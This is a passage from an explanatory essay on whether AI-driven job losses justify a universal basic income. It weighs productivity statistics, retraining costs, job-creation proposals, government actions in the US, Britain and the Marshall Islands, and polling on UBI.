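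Quarterly productivity figures fluctuate, however. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a full-year increase of 2.1%, about the American average since 1947. If AI had replaced a tenth of all working hours with no loss of output, productivity would have risen by 11%. The gains may come later, or people pushed out of productive office jobs may be lowering the average by taking less productive ones. But 2.1% is hard to reconcile with displacement large enough to justify replacing wages.

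Amodei's condition would be much closer to being met if employment and real wages both fell for several years while productivity rose quickly, and if hiring did not recover when borrowing got cheaper. So far the United States has a slump in one part of the labour market and a long decline in labour's share of income, and economists can explain much of both without AI.

### Whether to prepare now

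Economists who accept all of this still disagree about what to do, mainly because they disagree about how much warning there will be.

The case for preparing early is that change may come quickly. IANS's *US* (2026) reports that Barr told the Yale audience there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, and that AI was making some workers more productive and even creating new occupations. But in the same speech he said the country should prepare for serious short-term disruption. Workers will find it hard to adjust if change comes quickly, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). HR Grapevine's *'Jobless boom'* (2026) reports that two days before Altman and Amodei gave their keynotes in New Delhi, Barr had described a worse possibility, a "jobless boom" in which output grows while many people become "essentially unemployable".

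Someone who takes that possibility seriously has a good reason to set up a payment system before anyone needs it.

Sceptics can argue that the American government may not need to prepare a UBI in advance, because it sent out cash quickly in 2020. Congress passed its pandemic relief law in late March, and the first payments reached people's bank accounts within about three weeks. But the pandemic closed offices across the country that same month, which made the emergency obvious. If hiring slowed gradually, Congress might not agree that there was an emergency at all. It also let the monthly child payments it introduced in 2021 lapse after only six months.

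A compromise, close to Anthropic's framework, is to write the law now and have payments start automatically at a set threshold. This would cost little while unemployment was low. But the unemployment rate, Anthropic's main trigger, would rise only slightly in response to the kind of damage seen so far. The share of recent graduates with a job would probably give an earlier warning.

Other economists would rely on insurance and retraining until the data look much worse. Current estimates support this approach. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 million to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade. Spending $20,000 on each of them would cost $22 billion a year over the decade, less than a hundredth of the cost of a UBI of $1,000 a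 month.

The same report shows why retraining might disappoint. Only about one worker in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and almost half have no well-established route into one. Roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential. Most declining jobs are among the worst paid, in fields such as office support and retail, while most growing ones are well paid, in fields such as healthcare, construction and management. A shop assistant of 50 might reasonably decide that several years of study for a nursing licence isn't worth it. Retraining is also a poor investment if AI learns to do the new job while the worker is still studying for it.

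The most optimistic economists expect new work to absorb people, as it did after 1947. Ramírez and colleagues think the economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Stacker's *As college graduates fret over finding jobs, a record shortage of workers* (2026) has a projected shortage in its headline. An ageing country needs more carers and has fewer people of working age, so a shortage is quite plausible. Paying everyone an income would make it worse if that discouraged even a few people from working.

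This is the best argument against acting now, but a shortage of workers should push wages up, and real wages fell over the past year. The shortage is projected for later, so the fall in wages doesn't rule it out. The shortage may also be in jobs that the graduates now struggling to find office work are neither trained for nor keen to do.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants the government to help create new jobs instead of relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. His main reason is that workers have more bargaining power when employers compete for them, because they get several offers and can ask for better pay and conditions.

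Supporters of basic income have long argued similarly that someone with money coming in can afford to turn down a bad job. In the OpenResearch trial, however, three years of payments did not move people into better jobs. Sperling's approach is more promising on this point, but it costs more per person. Creating 1.5 million jobs at $40,000 a year would cost $60 billion a year in wages alone, compared with $18 billion to pay 1.5 million people $1,000 a month. In return, the public would get the care and teaching. The plan would stop making sense only if AI or robots became better at those jobs too, and people did not mind having them do the work.

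### What governments have done

According to Reuters, the American midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure. Someone who objects to a nearby data centre may want it stopped without wanting a share of its profits, so this backlash was not the same as a vote for income support.

The Trump administration has shown more interest in measuring AI's effects and owning a stake in AI companies than in paying people an income. Work Shift's *fomo on economic mobility* reports that the White House wants to track how AI affects the tasks that make up people's jobs. President Trump liked the idea of a public stake in AI companies, and his officials discussed one with OpenAI. But David Sacks, while he was the president's AI adviser, dismissed the idea that people would live on government benefits instead of working, calling it a fantasy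 of the left. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh has appointed a task force on AI and the economy. The task force can influence interest rates, but only Congress could create a UBI.

Several bills in Congress deal with parts of the problem. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced one in November 2025 that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI, positions they left unfilled because of it, and related hiring and retraining. These reports would supply some of the data Amodei has asked for, and could reveal the slowdown in hiring that layoff figures miss. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman proposed a three-year federal trial of guaranteed income that would give 10,000 people enough to rent a two-bedroom home. Sanders's 50% tax on AI stock would raise by far the most money, but it is hard to see how Congress could pass it under a president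 whose former AI adviser calls it stupid.

Training attracts support from both parties more easily. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, leads RAISE US with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana. Two dozen large companies and philanthropies backed its launch in June, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Training schemes give employers skilled staff and don't require agreement on a new tax. Its work on training also gives RAISE US a professional interest in concluding that workers need help moving between jobs, which is a reason to check its trend line but not to dismiss its figures.

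The Trump Accounts, created by a tax law of July 2025, are the closest Congress has come to enacting a universal stake. The government puts a one-off $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Children generally can't withdraw the money until they turn 18, far too late to help anyone who loses a job to AI this decade, but a later Congress could use the accounts to make further payments. By contrast, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota had banned local guaranteed income programmes by the end of 2024.

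In Britain, the investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that some sort of UBI might be needed to soften the blow for industries that AI wipes out, along with a way for people to retrain throughout their lives. He said people in government were talking about it, but it was not official policy. He seemed to be describing support for particular workers, which would be closer to a guaranteed income.

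One country, the Marshall Islands, introduced a national UBI shortly before the New Delhi summit, for reasons unrelated to AI. In November 2025 the Pacific state of about 40,000 people began paying every resident citizen around $200 every three months. The money comes from a trust fund set up under an agreement with the United States, partly as compensation for nuclear tests. The program is a working example of what Altman prefers, a public fund that pays everyone. But even in the Marshall Islands, about $800 a year only supplements other income.

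### What voters say

Support for UBI depends on the country and on how pollsters describe it. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 45% of Americans favoured and 54% opposed a federal UBI of about $1,000 a month for all adult citizens, whether or not they work. In an earlier survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48% supported UBI as a way to help Americans who lose their jobs because of AI. When Gallup and Northeastern asked a similar question in 2019, support was 43% in the United States, 75% in Canada and 77% in Britain.

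All these polls predate ChatGPT, so respondents were imagining a distant problem, and their views may well have changed. Gallup also asked about a sympathetic group of recipients without giving an amount or mentioning that a UBI would pay everyone else too. In follow-up questions in the first Gallup survey, fewer than half of the Americans who supported the idea were willing to pay higher taxes for it themselves, while 80% thought the companies that benefit from AI should pay more.
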